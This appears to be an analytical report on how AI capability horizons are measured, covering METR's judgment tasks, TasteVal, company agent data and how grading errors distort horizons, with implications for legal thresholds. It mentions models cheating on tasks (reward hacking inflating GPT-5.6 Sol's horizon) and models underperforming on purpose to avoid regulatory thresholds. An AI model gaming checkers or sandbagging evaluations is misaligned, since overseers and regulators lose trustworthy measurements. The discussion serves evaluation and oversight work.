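This training probably helps them find real defects quickly, but it may also lead them to check the agent's product more carefully than the freelancer's. Evaluators who are impressed that a machine made the product might instead be too lenient, so any bias could go in either direction. The developers could measure the bias by having some evaluators judge the same pairs without labels.

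Epoch AI has a similar problem if the researcher who runs the models also grades their work. Knowing which company made a model could affect the score, especially on matters of taste. When Claude Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from examples of Epoch AI's style, it included too much information, while Epoch AI's own designer made a clean, simple chart. Epoch AI can reasonably prefer the simple chart because it would publish it. But another organisation might want more detail, and a grader who expects clutter from a particular model may notice it sooner. A colleague could remove the names and shuffle the models' work together with the designer's before grading. Graders would still sometimes guess who made the work from its style, as GDPval's did, but removing the names and shuffling the work takes almost no effort and should reduce the bias.

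The Remote Labor Index also lacks a human score to compare the agents with. Its standard is the original freelancer's product, but a second competent freelancer wouldn't always meet that standard either, just as METR's maintainers rejected some human patches that their projects had already merged. If second freelancers passed on 70% of the projects, a score of 41.3% would be about 59% of the human rate. Mazeika and colleagues could measure the human rate by commissioning second versions of a few dozen projects and mixing them in with the agents' work. This would also solve much of the blinding problem, because evaluators would no longer know whether the product they were judging came from an AI.

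## METR's November 2026 tasks that call for judgment

Epoch AI grades a model's work by asking whether it would accept the same work from an employee. METR now does something similar in part of its testing. In its update of November 20, 2026, METR kept the time horizon for work that a program can check and added a few *judgment tasks*, where nobody can check success quickly or with a program. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR's staff decide whether they could use it. METR needed new tasks because its existing ones had stopped showing what the best models can't do.

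### When the hardest tasks set no upper bound

In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. For example, if a model reliably fails tasks that take an expert a week, it is fairly safe to say that it can't complete a month-long project unsupervised. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. It occasionally misread nuanced instructions, but METR concluded that these tasks could not bound the model's abilities and that it would have to develop more hard tasks.

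METR still judged Mythos 5 unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said the results were consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and that a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this. The test results alone are weak evidence that the model is on trend, because a suite that can't set an upper bound can't rule out a model far above it. METR's observations from a separate, more open-ended research task are more useful, because Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise, and a project of several weeks depends on many such choices. However, this was only one task.

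By September, METR was relying mainly on information from the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores for 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its staff, and ran only a few tests of its own. One of these tests, Sunlight, asks an agent to do open-ended research and write a report. METR (2026) called the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, mainly because of information from Anthropic and a strong result in a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but was uncertain.

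Internal evidence can cover real work that no benchmark contains, but outsiders often can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation, whereas anyone with access to the model and the tasks could repeat a test.

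### The longer suite

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new suite, TH2, which includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

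In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months. Horizons would grow about 10-fold in a year at the new rate, compared with 7-fold at the old one. The difference could easily come from the change of tasks. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and if METR overestimated the times for only the longest tasks, the newest horizons would be too long and the doubling time too short.

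The recent growth has still been faster than a well-informed forecaster expected. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In March, Cotra, who has since joined METR, called that forecast much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so models reached the higher figure more than a month before the year ended, although on a different suite.

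These horizons describe work with a checkable result, and progress there may not carry over to other work. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so works best when a program can check the result. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify. METR added the judgment tasks to test abilities that matter for automating AI research but are harder to reward in this way.

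### Designing an evaluation and scoring arguments

An evaluation can seem well designed and still be useless. Suppose a model proposes to test whether agents can find a fault in the code that trains a language model. The idea is relevant, and a program could grade the results. But if the agent can read the code's version history, it may find the fault by looking up the last change. An experienced evaluator might notice this problem in minutes, while someone with less experience might spend weeks building the test before discovering it. METR's staff therefore have to predict how a design would work in practice, and their scores can be too high or too low.

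METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Newsroom America also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal also reports both findings and concludes that the designs are promising but not usable.

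Both accounts could be true. The bar may be lower than METR's standard for adopting a design, or the rating may describe a model's work as a whole rather than any one design. The quoted rating is better evidence of METR's view than a paraphrase in the press, but neither account includes the number of designs the staff scored. If one design in five were usable, a sample of five would contain no usable design about a third of the time. The improvement over a year is therefore more informative than the count of zero.

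A count of zero is also less bad for the models if the same staff would rarely accept a human colleague's first proposal. The human acceptance rate could be low too, since experienced researchers discard many of their own ideas for evaluations. METR could measure it by mixing unlabelled human proposals with the models', as it did in its code review.

In the other judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) had already used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The grading differs from that of the evaluation-design task because, once people have rated the arguments, a program can compare any number of models with those ratings. But if philosophers disagree about an argument, a model that matches their average rating may not have found the better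 answer, and a model will lose marks wherever it is right and they are wrong.

METR has only a few judgment tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Two tasks can show that models have weaknesses the time horizon misses, but not yet how quickly those weaknesses are disappearing.

### TasteVal: research judgment measured in computing time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published a month earlier, seems to contradict METR's result. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose machine-learning experiments more efficiently than human experts. The paper divides "research taste" into picking problems worth solving, designing experiments and interpreting the results. It tests only the last two, on eight tasks in which the problem is fixed.

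Jaffe and Sherburn keep those eight tasks secret, but they published one that they didn't use. The researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts unseen text, with every language counting equally. The pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu pages more than four times. The researcher has to decide whether that is worthwhile, which pages to discard as spam, and which experiments would answer such questions with the fewest resources.

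The researcher, who may be a model or a person, describes experiments only in words, so that the tasks test this judgment separately from programming skill. A second agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs each experiment and reports back without knowing whether the researcher is human. The researcher sees a score on one set of data, but the final result is based on a hidden set. Each attempt can use 40 hours of computing on a single powerful chip within 120 hours of real time.

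Jaffe and Sherburn then ask how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here *s* is the lower of the two final scores, and *C*(*s*) is the computing time used to reach it. For the side with the lower score, *C*(*s*) is set to its whole budget. If an expert reaches a score by the end of the 40 hours and a model first reaches the same score after 20 hours, *M* is 2. Graders don't have to judge whether an experiment was clever, because good choices reduce the computing time needed to reach a given score.

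The human comparison is fairly demanding. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, paid each for 4 to 16 hours of reading beforehand, and used only the best human attempt on each task. They didn't allow AI help with designing or interpreting experiments. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, so this result comes from seven. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

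A multiplier of 2.3 can come from a much smaller lead in quality, because most experiments bring large gains early and small ones later. Suppose an expert reaches 98% of their final score after 20 hours and takes another 20 to gain the last 2%. A model that does 2% better throughout will reach the expert's final score at about 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2. This may help explain why, in TasteVal, the multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, while final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

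Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model judge to search every attempt for submissions that broke the rules, and people confirmed each flag before discarding anything. They found no violations in the official submissions of the latest models.

### Whether fast feedback explains the difference

TasteVal's tasks are deliberately easy to verify. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little random variation, so a researcher can test one idea after another and get a reliable score for each. Someone designing an evaluation for METR doesn't have a score like this to improve.

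To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model never saw its score and didn't know how the hidden score was calculated:

| Model | Multiplier with scores visible | Multiplier with scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Both models lost at least half their efficiency. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also favors the experts, who had worked with visible scores. The test did not include Opus 5.5, but if its multiplier also fell by half, it would still be about level with experts who could see their scores. Fast feedback therefore probably explains some of the contrast with METR's result, but not all of it.

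The rest may come from what the model has to decide. Even with the score hidden, TasteVal supplies the problem and clearly states what the submission must do. In METR's task the model also has to decide what is worth measuring, which is closer to picking a problem, the part of research taste that TasteVal leaves out. The hidden-score versions do involve a little evaluation design, because both models built their own tests to track progress. Opus 4.5 mostly took its tests from its own training data, and they often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess about the hidden set. This fits METR's finding that newer models are better at designing evaluations.

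Models also remain weaker than experts at some of the judgment TasteVal does cover. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This does little harm on TasteVal, because scoring has low noise and a hidden test corrects the final result. In a long project without a reliable score, an agent could spend weeks building on an improvement that was only due to chance.

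A model judge classified none of 540 official submissions from models as containing an invented component, meaning one that didn't exist in the literature. This is weaker evidence of the models' limits than it seems, because the experts' submissions contained none either. Most of the experts combined known methods, so these tasks may not require invention within 40 hours of computing.

### OpenAI's data on its own researchers' tasks

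TasteVal and METR's suite both use tasks built as tests, but AI companies can also look at how agents do on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, examines such work inside the company. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

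Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. An agent's overall success rate therefore depends heavily on its mix of tasks. At these rates, it would be 68% with four checks for every coding task, and 36% with four coding tasks for every check.

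The 46% also depends on who decides that a task is finished, and when. A researcher who accepts code on delivery may find a bug a week later, which makes the original success a false pass. If success requires that nobody helped the agent, a result that needs one small correction counts as a complete failure. A model judge that grades from the logs could count a researcher's silence as approval when the researcher had given up. If a second researcher graded a random sample some weeks later, the results would show how much these choices matter.

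In September, OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report under the same main title, defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could qualify and still fail often on everyday requests, including more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, because the definition sets no success rate and covers only well-defined tasks.

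### Naam's objection

Naam (2026), an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such internal data undermine forecasts based on METR's time horizon. He estimates the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time on real work. Faisal gives the results as about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam compares these with the METR-style horizons he predicts from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He concludes that mechanically graded tests favour clear-cut tasks and miss the messiness of real work.

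Naam also gives larger ratios of 177 and 133, but these compare the companies' agents with an estimate for the best model anywhere on September 1. The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare matching models. They also roughly agree with METR's November result. Based on the usual difference between 50% and 80% horizons in METR's earlier data, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours. That is 25 to 38 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so Naam's method of predicting horizons did not create the gap.

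His choice of 80% reliability does make it larger. If agents succeed on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours and 80% of tasks that take 16 minutes, a logistic curve through those points puts OpenAI's internal 50% horizon at a little over two hours. METR's figure of about 40 hours is around 18 times as long. This assumes that both OpenAI figures describe the same agents.

Several differences between the tests could explain much of what remains:

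| Difference | Evidence | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whose time sets the length of a task | Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers | 5 to 18 times |
| Who decides success | Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 50 minutes by tests and 8 by maintainers' reviews | About 6 times |
| Whether anyone could finish the task | Calculation below, with 15% of tasks impossible | 4 times |

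METR's human times are mostly measurements or estimates of how long a task takes someone new to the code or problem. If OpenAI's times are for researchers who know the project well, a task that takes them 16 minutes might take an outsider between 80 minutes and almost five hours. The agent is more like the outsider, unless the researcher explains the background.

Impossible tasks matter because ordinary requests can be contradictory, or need data that the agent isn't allowed to open. If a share *u* of tasks is impossible and the rest follow METR's curve with a slope of 1, the chance of success is

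$$p = \frac{1-u}{1+t/h}$$

With no impossible tasks, the 80% horizon is *h*/4. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon falls to *h*/16, while its 50% horizon falls by only 30%. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Benchmark developers try to remove impossible tasks, so the horizons they measure avoid most of this reduction. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum, and his adjusted figure for OpenAI may already allow for part of it.

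The three effects overlap, so multiplying them together would be wrong. But any two of them could account for most of a 33-fold gap, even if the agent were no worse at a given piece of work. The best reply to Naam is that METR measures the difficulty of the self-contained tasks an agent can do, while the company data measure how often a busy researcher gets what they wanted. The company data are the better guide for someone who plans to hand research over to agents next month, but they don't show that METR's trend is wrong.

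Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. Faisal reports that it has roughly tripled since June. The differences in the table can't explain this growth if they have stayed the same, because they would shorten every horizon by a constant factor, but a change in what people delegate could. As agents improve, researchers begin to give them vaguer jobs that would take just as long, as well as tidy, well-described ones. Success at a given length may then hardly rise, even though the agents are doing harder work. OpenAI could check this by giving its October agents a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in June and having the same people judge both sets of results.

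## How grading errors shift a measured time horizon, and how to correct for them

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to pass-or-fail grades, so wrong grades move the result. The size of the shift depends on two rates. The *false-pass rate*, *f*, is the share of bad runs that the checker passes, and the *false-fail rate*, *g*, is the share of good runs that it fails. If an agent really succeeds with probability *p* on tasks of a given length, the measured success rate follows the same formula as the scores from PaperBench's model judge:

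$$q = p(1-g) + (1-p)f$$

Setting *q* to one half and solving for *p* gives the agent's true success rate at the length where the measured curve crosses 50%:

$$p = \frac{0.5-f}{1-f-g}$$

Suppose an agent has a true 50% time horizon of 40 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles (a slope *β* of about 0.87 in METR's formula). It succeeds on 65% of 20-hour tasks and 35% of 80-hour tasks. If the checker passes a fifth of the bad runs and never fails a good one, the measured success rate is 50% where the true rate *p* is 0.375, so the measured horizon is about 72 hours. If the checker instead fails a fifth of the good runs and never passes a bad one, the measured rate is 50% where *p* is 0.625, and the measured horizon is about 22 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as they recently have, either error shifts the measured horizon by about as much as three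 months of progress would.

For any true horizon *h*, the measured one is

$$h_{\text{measured}} = h\left(\frac{0.5-g}{0.5-f}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The slope matters a good deal. In its March note, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour, which implies a slope of only about 0.4 per doubling. On a flatter curve the same grading error moves the crossing further:

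| False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Measured horizon, slope 0.6 | Measured horizon, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 0.1 | 0 | 52 | 59 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 72 | 97 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 115 | 196 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 257 | 650 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 22 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 40 | 40 |

If the false-pass rate *f* reaches 0.5, the measured success rate never falls below 50%, however long the tasks are, so there is no horizon to report. Real evaluations can come close to this. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's horizon rose from 11.3 hours to more than 270 when METR counted cheating as success. If the lower figure is right, a constant false-pass rate of roughly 0.42 to 0.47 would be enough to produce the higher one.

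METR's review of SWE-bench patches offers a rough check on the formula. About 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests, and about 33% were mergeable after METR's adjustment. If every mergeable patch passed, then about 37% of the unmergeable ones did too. With a slope of 0.6, that rate would make a measured horizon nearly five times too long, which is close to the sixfold gap between METR's two estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

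### Errors that cancel at 50% and not at 80%

Equal false-pass and false-fail rates leave the 50% horizon unchanged but still distort the 80% horizon. With both rates at 0.1, the example agent's 50% horizon stays at 40 hours, while its 80% horizon drops from about 8 hours to about 4. False fails distort the horizon most at high reliability, because the measured success rate can't rise above 1 − *g*, where *g* is the false-fail rate. False passes distort the 50% horizon more than the 80% horizon.

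METR's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 showed that failures on very short tasks flatten the fitted curve and can lengthen the 50% horizon. If a broken test wrongly fails an agent on a five-minute task, the agent's estimated success rate on ten-hour tasks can therefore rise.

### A false-pass rate that rises with length

*f* is constant in the formula, but it probably rises with task length, because longer projects have more untested requirements and give the agent more chances to exploit the checker.

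Imagine a checker that makes no false passes on one-hour tasks, with *f* rising by 0.04 for each doubling of length after that. At 40 hours *f* is about 0.21. With the same slope of 0.6, the measured horizons would be:

| True horizon | Measured horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 15.5 hours |
| 20 hours | 37 hours |
| 40 hours | 95 hours |

The true horizon has doubled twice, but the measured one has grown sixfold, or about 2.6 doublings. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true one of about 4.7 months. An error that grows with task length makes progress look faster, whereas a constant error shifts every model's horizon by the same factor and does not change the trend. Testers can detect a growing error only by having people review work on the longest tasks.

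### Correcting the pass rate with a sample of reviews

Expert review of every run is usually too expensive, but testers can grade every run by program and have experts review a random sample of the passes and of the fails. To correct the automatic success rate, they add the average difference between the experts' verdicts and the program's grades (expert minus program).

Suppose an agent makes 300 runs and 70% pass. Experts review 60 of them at random, overturning 18 passes and 3 fails. The average difference is (3 − 18)/60, or −25 points, so the corrected success rate is 45%. Its standard error comes from the formula for two-phase sampling, in which testers measure everything cheaply and a subsample carefully:

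$$SE^2 = \frac{s_Y^2}{N} + \left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right)s_D^2$$

Here *N* is the number of runs, *n* is the number reviewed, *s*²_Y is the variance of the experts' verdicts (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), and *s*²_D is the variance of the differences. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if experts reviewed every run. The second is the uncertainty added by reviewing only some of them, and it is small if the checker and the experts usually agree.

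| | Poor checker | Better checker |
|---|---|---|
| Passes overturned, out of 60 reviews | 18 | 6 |
| Fails overturned | 3 | 2 |
| Corrected success rate | 45% | 63% |
| Standard error, combined design | 6.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Standard error, the 60 reviews alone | 6.4 points | 6.2 points |

The better checker makes the combined estimate noticeably more precise than the average of the 60 reviews alone, while the poor checker makes it slightly less precise. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a way to measure this, the *effective sample size*, which is the number of reviews that would give the same precision without a program. The 60 reviews have an effective sample size of about 93 with the better checker and about 53 with the poor one.

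The checker's grades on all 300 runs make it possible to correct for luck in which 60 the experts reviewed. If the checker passed 50 of those 60, when its pass rate on all 300 would predict about 42, the experts probably saw an unusually good batch, and the correction allows for that.

Statisticians call the general method *prediction-powered inference*. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits it to Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023 and cites a growing number of applications to AI evaluation. *PPI is the difference estimator*, a paper cited in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026), traces the idea to earlier work in survey sampling.

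Newer versions fix the problem with poor checkers. The estimator in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the automatic grades by an adjustable weight, *λ*. A weight of 1 gives the simple correction above, and a weight of 0 uses the reviews alone. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the checker is biased. With a good choice of *λ*, it is also at least as precise as the reviews alone, though a poor checker adds very little precision. In the two examples, the best weights are about 0.4 and 0.75, which reduce the standard errors to 6.1 and 4.8 points.

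Testers can get almost the same benefit by fixing the mix in advance, for example by reviewing exactly 42 passes and 18 fails. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) distinguishes between the gain from choosing the sample well and the gain from correcting the estimate afterwards. Reviewing flagged runs, as METR does, is a sensible way to find cheating, but reviewing only those runs can't show how many unflagged passes are bad or how many fails are good. Reviewers also shouldn't know the automatic grade, because it may influence their verdict.

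### From a corrected pass rate to a corrected horizon

The same reviews give estimates of *f* and *g*. *f* is the share of bad runs that the checker passes, which is easy to confuse with the share of its passes that reviewers overturn. Reviewers judged 22 of the better checker's 60 reviewed runs bad, and the checker had passed 6 of those, so its *f* is 27%. If it had passed 42 of the 60 runs, reviewers overturned only 14% of its passes (6 of 42). With a *g* of 5% and a slope of 0.6, this checker would more than double the measured horizon. The poor checker passed 18 of 33 bad runs, or 55%. If that rate held at every task length, the measured curve would never cross 50%.

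Testers could put these estimates into the formula for *q* and fit the true curve through it. If *f* varies with task length, they need a separate estimate for each range of lengths, which uses up reviews quickly. With 15 reviews on the longest tasks, the correction for those tasks would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points even with the better checker. With a slope of 0.6, success falls about 15 points per doubling of task length near the crossing, so 9 points corresponds to 0.6 of a doubling, or about two months of progress.

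These standard errors also assume that the 300 runs are independent, which they wouldn't be if the agent attempted each task several times. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, while METR's model with independent runs would predict about 60%. According to METR's figures, GPT-5 always passed a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third, which suggests a correlation of about 0.7 between runs on the same task. With 50 tasks and six runs of each, that would raise the better checker's standard error from 5.0 points to about 7.2. Reviews should therefore cover as many different tasks as possible.

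The correction also replaces the program's standard with the reviewers', so any mistakes the reviewers make affect the corrected horizon. If reviewers are as strict as METR's maintainers, who rejected about a third of the human patches their projects had once accepted, the corrected horizon will be too short.

### What expert review would cost

A modest programme might cover 30 long tasks, with three runs of each and two reviewers spending six hours on every run:

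$$30 \times 3 \times 2 \times 6 = 1{,}080 \text{ hours per model}$$

That is about six and a half months of full-time work. At the $100 an hour that OpenAI assumed for PaperBench, it would cost $108,000, before paying anyone to settle disagreements. METR spent 2,529 hours on human attempts for its original suite, but it can reuse those times for every new model, while each model's work needs its own review. Reviewing ten models a year would take 10,800 hours, the full-time work of five or six specialists.

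Six hours is also a short time to review a project of several weeks. At the pace of GDPval's experts, reviewing a 160-hour project would take 43 hours, which would raise the total to about 7,700 hours per model. Reviewers with six hours would have to rely on automatic tests for most of the checking and spend their own time on design, unexplained results and flagged parts of the log.

The obvious way to save review time is to review only one of the three runs per task. If runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.7, reviewing all 90 runs gives a standard error of about 8.2 points on a success rate near 50%. Reviewing one run per task takes 360 hours and gives a standard error of 9.1 points. The 720 hours saved would be more useful on additional tasks, if the testers could get them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning how many cases people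 must label. It warns that planners who treat automatic grades as experts' verdicts will choose too small a sample. A small pilot review would show testers how often the checker is wrong before they commit to the full review.

### Other errors in the same number

Even with perfect grading, the horizon would be uncertain, because METR's human completion times are rough and some are odd. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's own task and 10 hours for the hard version.

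ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons in November 2026 with this uncertainty included, and the confidence intervals became 14% wider. The increase was small because independent errors on many tasks mostly cancel, but systematic errors don't. If the people METR timed were all faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler notes that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time and that the available data can't test.

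Random errors in human times also inflate the horizons of agents that solve the longest tasks, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times came out too high. To estimate the size of this bias, METR added noise to the times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR considers the result very uncertain.

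| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| False-pass rate of 0.2, slope 0.6 | 1.8 times too long |
| False-fail rate of 0.2, slope 0.6 | 1.8 times too short |
| Systematic error in human times | Up to 2.3 times in either direction |
| Random error in human times | Perhaps 1.4 times too long for the best models, but possibly no effect or as much as 2.5 times |
| Choice of curve | Alternatives are up to 35% lower for recent models |
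| Which tasks are in the suite | Often 2 times in either direction |

Grading error is therefore about as large as the other main uncertainties, but METR's confidence intervals don't include it, because METR calculates them as if every recorded grade were correct. The intervals do include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR thinks is the largest source.

The shape of the curve determines how far a given grading error moves the crossing. Nguyen and Fithian fitted two flexible curves, and both predicted held-out results better than METR's approach on all 12 measures, though for the strongest agents the fits were nearly the same. A larger problem is that METR's suite had no tasks over 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same relationship beyond that point. If the slope halved to 0.3 per doubling, a false-pass rate of 0.2 would turn a true horizon of 40 hours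 into a measured one of about 130.

Extrapolating the trend is even riskier. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's data. All four fit the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

Someone who wants to rely on an agent without checking its work may need 99% reliability, and a 99% horizon is especially sensitive to grading errors. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every range of lengths. That estimate is plausible because an agent with a 1% failure rate would still pass all of 300 independent tasks about 5% of the time. Wrong grades would also have to be far rarer than 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

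### What a legal trigger would need

A law could impose a duty when a measured horizon passes a threshold. The LessWrong proposal, for example, would halt development when METR's 50% horizon passes two months, or about 330 working hours. With a false-pass rate of 0.2 and a slope of 0.6, a model with a true horizon of 183 hours would trigger that halt. According to its January note, METR was trying to estimate the long-run trend, and the exact horizon of any particular model mattered less. Constant grading errors barely affect that trend, but they can push a model's measured horizon past a legal threshold.

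The law would need to set the acceptance rules before anyone runs the test, because each rule can change the result. The rules include what counts as cheating and how to score it, which curve to fit, whose times determine the length of a task, and what standard reviewers apply. METR says that different conventions for human times alone could change horizons by more than 25%, and the choice of how to score cheating made a far larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

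Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, where AI is plausibly the cause. The policy doesn't specify exactly how to measure progress or who decides whether the threshold has been met, which leaves room for interpretation, as a recent dispute shows. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same policy alongside METR's outside assessment and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed it.

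There would have to be many tasks, and they would have to stay secret. *how to game the metr plot* pointed out in December 2025 that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that then determined the best models' horizons, and that their topics were public. A developer could train on similar tasks, even by accident, and raise its score without a matching gain in general ability. Under a legal threshold, a developer would instead have an incentive to make its model underperform on the test. Secrecy makes that harder too, because a model can't easily underperform on tasks it doesn't recognise. This second reason for secrecy is an inference, and a model could still do badly on everything that looks like a test.

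Reviewers would need to be independent of the developer in both who pays them and what they may publish. METR's evaluations show how difficult this is under voluntary arrangements. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR accepted the company's right to redact non-public information but kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. That right is a useful minimum, but a regulator making a binding decision would need to see the evidence itself, even if the public couldn't.

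The case for an appeal is also an inference from the error rates above. A developer facing a burdensome duty should be able to challenge particular grades before new reviewers who don't know the original verdict. But developers would contest only the passes, since overturning a pass shortens the measured horizon. If false passes and false fails both occurred at a rate of 0.1, they would cancel out at a 50% success rate. An appeal process that removed half the false passes and none of the false fails would make the measured horizon about 13% too short. To avoid this, the regulator could send a random sample of fails to the same reviewers. The regulator would also have to retire disputed tasks once the developer had seen them, or let an outside expert examine them on the developer's behalf.

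Finally, the law would have to state an error range and say how to use it. Testers should fix the number of reviews in advance. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* notes that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a single sample size chosen beforehand. If the number weren't fixed, either side could keep asking for more reviews until the result fell on its preferred side of the threshold.

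The law would also have to specify whether the duty begins when the lower or upper end of the range passes the threshold. Waiting for the lower end avoids imposing the duty by mistake but delays it. Using the upper end imposes the duty sooner, but sometimes wrongly. Cotra gives the 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. If the ratio between the two ends stayed the same and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the duty would begin about 13 months earlier using the upper end.
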